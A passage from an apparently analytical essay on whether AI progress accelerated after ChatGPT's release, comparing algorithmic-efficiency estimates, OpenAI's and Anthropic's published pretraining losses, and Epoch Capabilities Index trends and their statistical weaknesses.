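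Combining the published estimates has the same fault. The estimates of 2.7x up to 2023 and 6x up to 2025 are not good evidence that the rate doubled, because the first is based on loss and the second on benchmarks, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. No published series measures efficiency in one way for several years on both sides of ChatGPT's release. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues have only about a year of data after the release, and Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a single rate to their whole period. The catch-up series starts in March 2023, after the release.

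A speedup would be hard to detect even in a consistent series. Narrowing the estimate to between 4.5 and 14.3 months took 11 years of models. With the same number of models per year, an estimate from only two years of data would be about 13 times as uncertain on a logarithmic scale, so even a doubling of the rate would be undetectable.

Individual inventions are easier to date than the overall trend, and two came close enough to the start of the race to make its effect harder to isolate. The Chinchilla correction came eight months before ChatGPT. Its saving of 2x to 4x equals 8 to 17 months of progress at the old rate, and developers would have been adopting it in models released in late 2022 and 2023. Efficiency could therefore have jumped just as the race began without the race causing it. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024. If they did improve efficiency 10x, that equals about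 28 months of normal pretraining progress, which makes them the best candidate for a break in the overall efficiency trend after 2022.

The evidence for a more recent speed-up is stronger. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated research at Anthropic and estimated that it had accelerated over the previous year, with AI itself causing 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic is probably progressing at more than twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's base models has also been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

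Those changes came more than three years after ChatGPT, but the race may have contributed to them through spending on experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra research compute is counted separately. He models progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so a company that quadruples its research compute with the same labour speeds up its progress by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. The exponents are assumptions, though, and nobody has fitted them to the years around 2022.

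### What the companies no longer publish

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. This appears to reverse the finding that scale contributed most from 2012 to 2023. He has seen Anthropic's internal results, so his statement deserves weight, but algorithms could account for a larger share of progress without having improved any faster than before.

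If compute grows 4x a year and efficiency grows 2.7x, algorithms account for 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth slows to 2x and efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms' share rises to 59%. The upper limit Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models implies roughly that slowdown in the compute used for its final training runs. Algorithms could therefore have become dominant at Anthropic because the compute used for those runs grew more slowly. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with companies using most of their compute for experiments.

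Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, because the leading companies have mostly stopped describing their methods. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, withheld the model's size, training compute and training method, citing the competitive landscape as one reason. Chinchilla had come with a full paper a year earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives a similar reason for the company's hesitation to publish its loss figures, which he says give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

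Secrecy can bias the estimates in either direction. Researchers can't run ablations on methods they don't know about, and they have to leave out models that have no compute estimate. The catch-up analysis excluded o1 for this reason. With o1 included, it would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, probably with less compute, and the measured rate of catch-up from there would have been lower. Estimates of progress at the frontier are more likely to be too low. If closed companies' methods have improved more than published ones, studies of open models understate progress in the years when the race should have affected it.

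The companies' recent disclosures only partly help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of AI's share of research work, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute, but not of efficiency.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of the figures a company could publish. The company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It estimates from its own scaling curves that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, a gain of 3.3x. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10x a year inside companies come from this kind of calculation. But part of the 3.3x exists only because the new run was bigger. Suppose the company used the 2026 methods to train a model with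 only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5x.

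## Prediction error of OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models

Pretraining loss is a base model's average error in predicting text it was not trained on. More training compute, better methods and better data all lower it, so it captures progress from all three without requiring an estimate of how an old method would have performed at a new scale. Companies rarely publish these values, but OpenAI released a series in November 2026 that starts before the chatbot race, and Anthropic released its own in December.

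### How to calculate the loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives every possible next token a probability. The tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", takes the natural logarithm and removes the minus sign. Doing this for every token and averaging the results gives the loss, also called log-perplexity. Here are two made-up models that differ only on the last word:

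| Token | Model A's probability | Error | Model B's probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 20% | 1.61 | 20% | 1.61 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 10% | 2.30 | 30% | 1.20 |
| Average (loss) | | 1.54 | | 1.17 |

A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, which is impossible because writers could sometimes have chosen a different word. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−0.91, or about 40%. Equal reductions in loss get harder as the loss falls. In the simple formula that Ho and colleagues started from, multiplying model size and training text by the same factor lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, so it makes sense to look at percentage changes as well as plain differences.

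The loss has some advantages over benchmark scores for dating a break. Benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right, but the loss can still fall. It is also measured on the base model, before reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. OpenAI says step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower it, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 therefore could not have directly caused a break in this series.

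The test text has to be new to the model, because a model can recall text it was trained on. OpenAI uses part of its private code. The annotated notes *GPT 4.5* quote members of the GPT-4.5 team, who called this codebase "a very good held out" and joked that a model is its prediction error on that code.

According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic also tests its models on its own code, and Kaplan warns that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. One company's code may be more predictable than the other's, and the companies may split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage with the same total error of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Slopes also depend on token size, so percentage changes are safer to compare.

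The same problem can affect comparisons between one company's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a new way of splitting text into tokens introduced with GPT-4o. If the new method needed 3% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.877 per token under the old method, and most of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would disappear.

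### OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5

Pachocki published losses for 13 models on 22 November 2026. The first two values below come from overfeed.news, and the others from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Release | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 |
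| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | Unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 |

The date for GPT-3.5 is the one Epoch AI uses, about a year before GPT-4. Keeping only models that clearly lowered the record gives three intervals:

| Interval | Fall in loss | Fall per year | Percentage fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
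| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 8% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.115 | 0.067 | 8% |

OpenAI's progress in pretraining slowed to about a fifth of its earlier rate during the first two years of the race. The faster fall in prediction error, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, came before the race, since GPT-4 already existed when ChatGPT came out. Dating GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT's release would make the slowdown look larger, because the first fall would then have taken only three and a half months. The rounding of GPT-4's value hardly matters, as it could change the second rate only to between 0.015 and 0.020 a year. The main weakness of the comparison is that the earlier rate comes from a single step between two models, which may not have been typical of OpenAI's progress before 2022.

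A lack of compute does not explain the slowdown. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) also credits improvements in the model's design and training. Together, these changes lowered the loss by less than half as much as the previous step did.

Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining never hit a plateau. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. They disagree mostly about GPT-4.5, which showed that a larger run could still lower the loss. But OpenAI called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and said it was not a replacement for GPT-4o. OpenAI then used less compute for GPT-5, and by Mowshowitz's reading GPT-5.5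 only roughly matched GPT-4.5's loss in April 2026. Part of the plateau therefore reflects OpenAI's decision to sell smaller, cheaper models.

### The bend in February 2026

METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a two-segment line to OpenAI's values, excluding the internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

At most six of the 13 models came out after the bend, and one of those is probably the internal model, so the second slope is based on few points. Even so, the change in slope is unlikely to be due to chance. If five models are spread evenly over nine months and scatter around the trend by 0.015, the standard error of their slope is about 0.03 a year. The slope changed by 0.134, more than four times as much, which would be convincing even after a search over many possible dates for the bend. The main caution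 is that some of the models share a base. GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, probably because they came from the same pretraining run, so the series has fewer independent points than it seems.

The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, about as much as it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Most of the earlier slope's steepness therefore comes from a step that was over before the race began. Without GPT-3.5, the earlier slope would be closer to zero and the speed-up would look larger than sevenfold. The recent slope is about twice as steep as the slope from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. METR's own estimate of the speed-up is roughly four to ten times, according to 机器之心.

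OpenAI may have caused the bend by training larger models, finding better methods or data, or using AI to speed up its research. New hardware also arrived at about the right time. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, and OpenAI trained the Codex version of that model entirely on GB200 systems. The bend came too late to be a quick response to competition, but new data centres could have contributed to it.

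A change in the training data could also lower this loss without improving the model as much in other ways. If OpenAI added more code to the mixture, its models would improve most at predicting code. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) therefore compares models trained on different data by their answers to benchmark questions, not by their loss on one fixed dataset. In its experiments with small models, the public datasets of 2025 gave a 12x gain in efficiency over those of 2019, while better model recipes gave 3.7x. Changes in data were therefore a large part of pretraining progress, and a test on code alone may overstate or understate their effect.

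The researcher Toby Ord, quoted by Mowshowitz, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. According to Kaplan, the loss can rise without the finished model getting worse if developers change how fast the model's adjustments shrink near the end of pretraining, add a second training objective or format the test text in an unfamiliar way. A few such changes between 2023 and 2025 could have hidden real progress, which would then have appeared all at once when OpenAI changed its methods again.

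Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. This would be the most useful addition, because it would separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods and data. Losses on other kinds of text would show whether the bend is specific to code, and knowing when each model finished training would help date the bend more accurately.

### Two years of research released at once

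The bend may also have come from research that had been building up for years. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem and then applied everything it had learned in the meantime. By then it also had far more chips than its earlier runs had needed, so it could train several larger models in quick succession. On this account, research never sped up, but its results reached released models late and close together.

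OpenAI's statements support this to some extent. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-5.5 came at the end of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. At the same launch, Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and predicted "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". The timing is also plausible, because gw estimates that five or six months separated GPT-5.5 from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

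The long-run average fits this explanation well. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.149 in three years and eight months, or 0.041 a year. That is about 5% a year, slower than the 8% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even after the steep fall of 2026, OpenAI's loss was still higher than it would have been at the earlier rate.

GPT-5.5 fits this explanation less well. If it brought together two years of research, it should have lowered the record sharply, but its loss was close to GPT-4.5's. Most of the fall in loss came in the next seven months. GPT-5.5 may have been much smaller than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI may then have applied the same methods at a larger scale, but it has not published the models' sizes. GPT-4.5 also shows that OpenAI's attempts to scale up had not failed completely. gw calls the explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" without claiming that it is definitely true, and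 criticises METR for leaving it out of its report. The criticism seems fair, because a backlog would produce a steep slope without any increase in the pace of research.

The next year or so should help to distinguish the two explanations. Loss should fall more slowly as a backlog runs out, but should keep falling quickly if the pace of research has lastingly increased. Starting from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early 2027 at the recent rate but not until spring 2028 at the old one. A deliberate slowdown would make this test unreliable, and Pachocki has proposed that developers commit to common limits based partly on loss until they can better understand and monitor their models.

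### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's first value is for Claude 1, released in March 2023, so its series has no baseline from before the race. 机器之心 gives these losses:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
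| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September or November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The loss of Anthropic's released models fell about 9% a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6% a year from there to Mythos Preview. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell about 12% a year if Fable 5.2 came out in September, as 机器之心 reports, or about 9% if it came out only in November, when it appeared at the top of Epoch AI's index. The loss stopped falling for a time in late 2024, when three Sonnet models in a row had the same loss, but Anthropic's models show nothing like OpenAI's sevenfold change. If better chips or methods available to every developer had caused that change, Anthropic's released models would probably show one of similar size. The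 difference is some evidence for a cause specific to OpenAI, such as a backlog.

机器之心 nevertheless describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026. That impression depends largely on the three internal models. Joining them to the released ones exaggerates the slope, because the chart shows released models from the date customers could use them but internal models from months earlier in their lives. METR avoided this problem by leaving OpenAI's internal model out of its fit. Among Anthropic's internal models alone, the loss fell from 0.238 to 0.225 in about three months, or roughly 20% a year, which is close to OpenAI's percentage rate since February. Three models over three months are too few to establish a trend, but if this rate continues, both companies will have sped up in the same year, and a backlog at OpenAI will no longer be enough to explain the change.

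### Models with similar loss and different ability

Kaplan's article also lists models whose losses and abilities don't match. It measures ability with the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores are best compared within a company, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
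|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it.

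Better pretraining lowered GPT-4.5's loss and improved its results on four tests, but it helped much less than reinforcement learning did on problems that call for long reasoning. GPT-4.5 answered 36.7% of the questions correctly on a mathematics competition, up from GPT-4o's 9.3%, but the small reasoning model o3-mini answered 87.3% correctly. On science questions, GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% and o3-mini scored 79.7%. GPT-4.5 scored higher than o3-mini on a broad test of knowledge in many languages (85.1% to 81.1%) and on a set of freelance programming jobs (32.6% to 10.8%).

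The slow fall in loss from 2023 to 2025 is therefore evidence about OpenAI's pretraining, but only weak evidence of how fast its products improved. The forum writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's benchmark scores began to rise faster in 2024, when its loss was almost flat. In 2026, by contrast, the fall in loss sped up, but METR found that the rise in the ECI did not speed up by nearly as large a factor, according to 机器之心.

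A model with lower loss can be less capable than another made within a month of it. Anthropic's internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5, which came out in September, but it also had a lower AECI score (175.8 against 177.4).

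## Combined benchmark scores

A base model's loss is a poor guide to what the finished product can do, so researchers also test abilities directly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A benchmark is informative only while models get some tasks right and others wrong. According to Epoch AI, scores on most benchmarks reach their ceiling within one to three years.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from October 2021, suited the models of 2022, but GPT-4 already scored 92% on it. GPT-4 scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems, so that test can hardly distinguish GPT-4 from older models. Neither test can be used to compare progress in 2022 with progress in 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to allow that comparison by placing many benchmarks on one scale.

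### How the index joins different tests

The method comes from the *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues. It borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope *α* is large if the questions are similarly hard, because a small gain in capability then raises the score a lot.

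A slope of 0.15 and a difficulty of 111 roughly fit the published GSM8K scores, and 0.3 and 138 roughly fit those for Mock AIME. The formula then gives these expected scores:

| Capability | GSM8K | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 50% | Below 0.1% |
| 126 (about GPT-4's level) | 90% | 3% |
| 138 | 98% | 50% |
| 150 (GPT-5's level) | Over 99% | 97% |

The index estimates the tests' difficulties, which are not known in advance, from models that took both. Suppose model A took only the easy test and model C only the hard one, and both scored 50%. Those scores alone are not enough to work out how far apart the models are. But model B took both tests, scoring 90% on the easy one and 3% on the hard one. Running the formula backwards puts B ln(0.9/0.1)/0.15, or 14.6 points, above the easy test's difficulty and 11.6 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore about 26 points harder,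 and C is about 26 points more capable than A. If B had scored 1% on the hard test, the gap would have been 30 points. Because one model's score can shift the estimate this much, the index relies on many models that took more than one test.

Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores without using release dates or training compute, so their method does not force capability to rise steadily. The current index uses 41 benchmarks and normally requires at least four scores per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score can shift when new results arrive, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. It is therefore safest to calculate differences between models within a single version of the index.

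### The slow year after GPT-4

In December 2025 Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 to look for a change in trend. It lowered the minimum to three scores for models from before 2023, which gave it 149 models, 17 of which set a record when they appeared. These are six of the 17:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82 to 110 |
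| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 117 to 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140 to 144 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 152 to 158 |

The record score rose 7.2 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then only 1.5 points in the next 13 months, the first full year of the chatbot race. It then rose 15 points in eight months, and nearly 13 points a year after that.

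The size of the slowdown in the year after GPT-4 depends on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. Epoch's table also lists a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that scores four points lower than the March one. If the lower score were right for both, the record would have risen 3.2 points in the year before GPT-4 and 5.4 points in the 13 months after it, and there would be no slowdown. The average rise over the two years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo was 4.2 points a year, far below the later rate. This average is more reliable because it doesn't depend on GPT-4's score.

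### The bend in April 2024

Epoch fitted a bent line to the 17 records and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best was 8 April 2024. The record rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. By resampling the models and repeating the fit, Epoch got these 90% intervals:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the bend | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |
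| Points a year before | 6 | 11 |
| Points a year after | 13 | 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.3 | 3.1 |

A bent line fits better than a straight one, by 5.2 points on AIC and 3.4 on BIC. Epoch searched for the bend across roughly the middle 80% of the dates. For a search that wide, Andrews's threshold is between 8.7 and 9.7, and the *F* statistic is just above it, at about 10. This is moderate evidence of a speed-up, because the threshold does not strictly apply to a bend in a trend and successive records are not independent.

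Ho and colleagues had already found that combined benchmark scores rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. They had decided to count only a ratio above 2 as an acceleration, so this result fell just short. Their method also produced false positives, reporting an acceleration in an average of 38% of cases when they ran it on simulated data that had none. The two findings aren't independent, since both use Epoch's benchmark data.

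One of the 17 records appears to have the wrong date. The December table dates Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132.3 to May 2024, but Epoch's other tables give that score to the September version and about five points less to the May version. Replacing that record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have held the record from June, moves the bend by about five weeks, to mid-May, and raises the ratio to 2.0.

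The date of the bend depends more on the assumption that the two lines must meet. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, just after Epoch's interval ends, and o1-mini scored well above every earlier model. Because the bent line cannot jump, it has to steepen earlier to reach o1-mini's score. With the corrected date, two separate lines, one for records before o1-mini and one from o1-mini onwards, fit slightly better than the bent line with the same number of coefficients. The April date is therefore weak evidence that the speed-up came before reasoning models.

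### Why the index cannot test November 2022

The series has too little data from before ChatGPT's release to rule out a break at the start of the race, even though Epoch's interval for the bend begins three and a half months after the release. Only four of the 17 records are older than ChatGPT, and they all come from the 97 days between Gopher and GPT-3.5. A line through those four rises 45 points a year, but this is a poor estimate of the normal rate of progress before the race, because the records cover so little time and the intervals for their scores are around 18 to 33 points wide.

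A trend line with a bend fixed at 30 November 2022 fits the scores hardly better than a straight line. The *F*-statistic is about 1, and with so few data points it would have to be about 4.6 to be significant. The estimated change in growth is 5 points a year, with a 90% interval from −4 to 15, which includes a slowdown, no change and a large acceleration.

The early models also strongly affect how large the later speed-up looks. From o1-mini onwards, progress averages 13.5 points a year. Before o1-mini, it averages 7.9 points a year with all the records included and the Gemini date corrected, so the speed-up is 1.7-fold. Leaving out the three models older than GPT-3.5, which date from the winter of 2021 to 2022, cuts the earlier average to 4.1 and raises the speed-up to 3.3-fold.

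Earlier data would help, but Epoch found only two usable record-setting models from 2019 and 2020 and left them out. Most of the tests used on those models are now too easy to separate good models, and the old models would score zero on many recent benchmarks. The index can therefore show that progress was faster after 2024 than in 2023, but it has no reliable rate from before the race to compare with either period.

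### Eight curves on four measures

Curves other than a bent line can also describe a speed-up. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared how well eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, predicted the next six months of data. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

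On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves with steadily increasing growth did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact rate. The result held when Epoch counted only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and when it corrected for more frequent releases.

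A single straight line best predicted WeirdML scores. Epoch suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, the speed-up was uneven across tasks. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real change could easily go undetected.

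This comparison, too, is about 2024 and later. For the ECI, Epoch fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and scored them only on their predictions after that. A close fit to 2022 or 2023 improved a curve's score only if it led to better predictions for later models.

### Reasoning models and the older kind

In a September 2026 update to the ECI part of this work, Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score among reasoning models had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. When o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the one for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. The change therefore looks like both a one-time jump and a faster rate of improvement.

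The line for non-reasoning models hides a change of its own. These are the scores of some of the models it is based on:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The highest score among non-reasoning models rose 0.3 points in the first year and 11 points in the second. These models were therefore improving at close to the later rate from spring 2024, months before o1 was released. Because these figures exclude reasoning models, they are better evidence of an early speedup than the date of the bend in Epoch's trend.

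Reinforcement learning may still have contributed to the speedup. One suggestion in the discussion of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* is that developers were already training models on problems with checkable answers before those models produced long chains of reasoning. Some people suspected this because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming. Another possibility is that developers were catching up after a slow year. Spring 2024 also falls within the period when computing power bought during the race could first have contributed to released models.

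Epoch's division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is partly a division by date, because Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. That leaves no later non-reasoning models for comparison. If progress had sped up in 2025 for some other reason, the change would look like an effect of reasoning models.

The faster trend has lasted longer than Epoch AI once expected. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* warned that the exceptional growth of 2024 and 2025 could soon slow, because companies were running out of computing power to keep expanding reinforcement learning. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* asked instead whether Anthropic's Mythos had risen above the trend. Epoch's September table does not include Mythos, but one straight line still fits the reasoning records up to June 2026. By mid-August the record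 was two points below that line, well within the usual scatter.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately

The record combines companies that progressed at different times. The forum writer nostalgebraist looked at them separately and found that OpenAI's trend changed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Epoch's September scores show the same pattern. The table gives each company's best score at the end of July 2023 and its gain in each of the following three years:

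| | Score in July 2023 | Gain to July 2024 | Gain to July 2025 | Gain to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 2.6 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Anthropic | 119.5 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| Google | 114.7 | 12.5 | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Record | 126.2 | 3.8 | 17.5 | 15.0 |

In the year after GPT-4, OpenAI improved slowly, while Anthropic and Google each gained more than ten points. Those two companies had started so far behind that the record score barely moved. If competition first brought other companies up to GPT-4's level, a series of record scores would not show most of that effect. But catching up is easier than leading, so these gains don't mean that OpenAI could have improved as fast.

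OpenAI's best score rose 2.9 points between March 2023 and August 2024. It then jumped 7.6 points in September 2024 with o1-mini, and rose about 16 points a year from there to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. OpenAI's switch to reasoning models accounts for most of the acceleration in the overall record.

Anthropic's scores rose about 13 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 7.5 points above its predecessor, but scores were already rising quickly, so the long-run trend hardly changed. From Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, scores rose 23 points a year, but the rate was only 15 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.8, which came out twelve days before Fable 5.

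Google's gain was largest in the second year and smallest in the third. A cause that affected every developer at once, such as a new generation of chips, would not by itself produce three such different patterns of gains.

### Whether the points are equal steps

The claim that progress doubled in speed assumes that a one-point gain at 150 represents as much capability as a one-point gain at 120. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that nothing in the data guarantees this. Under the S-shaped curve σ, a rise in score from 27% to 50% represents one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% represents three. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but give different distances between them. The post compares the index to IQ, whose points are equal steps only by convention.

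Epoch, by contrast, describes the scale as linear in its FAQ, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about equally well. This supports the critic's claim that the data cannot show which curve is right. Ho and colleagues do not report whether the April 2024 bend still appears when the straight line is used.

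The critic concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad shape of the chart. Whatever the units, Anthropic and OpenAI cannot both have improved at a constant rate, provided the order of their models is right. Between July 2023 and July 2024, Anthropic went from below OpenAI to above it, so it gained more. Over the following year it went from above OpenAI to below it, so it gained less. This comparison doesn't show which company changed pace, or whether the record sped up.

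### Whether the tests favoured the new models

The critic's larger worry is that adding newer benchmarks to the index could make the newest models look more capable in general when they had improved mainly in a few subjects. People design tests to distinguish between the models of their day, and many of the tests that appeared from 2024 on were about mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, all of which reasoning models are good at.

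Benchmarks released since 2024 also separate models more sharply, with slopes that the critic found to be about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The formula is meant to allow for this, but it can do so correctly only if every benchmark follows the same S-shape. Otherwise, some of the sharper separation may look like faster growth in capability. WeirdML, which has a fairly shallow slope, shows no speed-up, and the critic thinks the mathematics index bends less than the ECI. The critic calls this evidence "far from conclusive".

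A single test with unchanged questions avoids the problem of joining old and new benchmarks. Scores on Mock AIME rose from 1% (GPT-4) to 7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in 15 months, then to 73% (o1) in the next six. But this jump doesn't address the first worry, because competition mathematics is one of the subjects in which reasoning models improved most.

The three measures on which Epoch found a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch also warns that other kinds of task may not have improved as much. Its separate scores for individual subjects cannot settle whether they did, because Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* page rules out using them for long-term trends. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores each model on four abilities instead of one, but this approach needs even more test results from the early years, when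 they are scarcest.

Deliberate optimisation for particular tests seems to be a smaller problem. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading companies report in their announcements with benchmarks they don't. Models scored higher on the reported benchmarks by the equivalent of about two and a half months of progress, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it cannot show whether optimisation increased around the time of the speed-up.

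Epoch also supports its finding with METR's time horizon, which began growing faster in 2024 too. Epoch's fit dates that change to October, while *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates it to April. The critic doubts that the two measures are independent. METR's tasks also combine an easier set followed by a harder one, and the trend steepens at about the point where models move from the first to the second. If the harder set separates models more sharply, the same flaw could have made both trends steepen in the same year.

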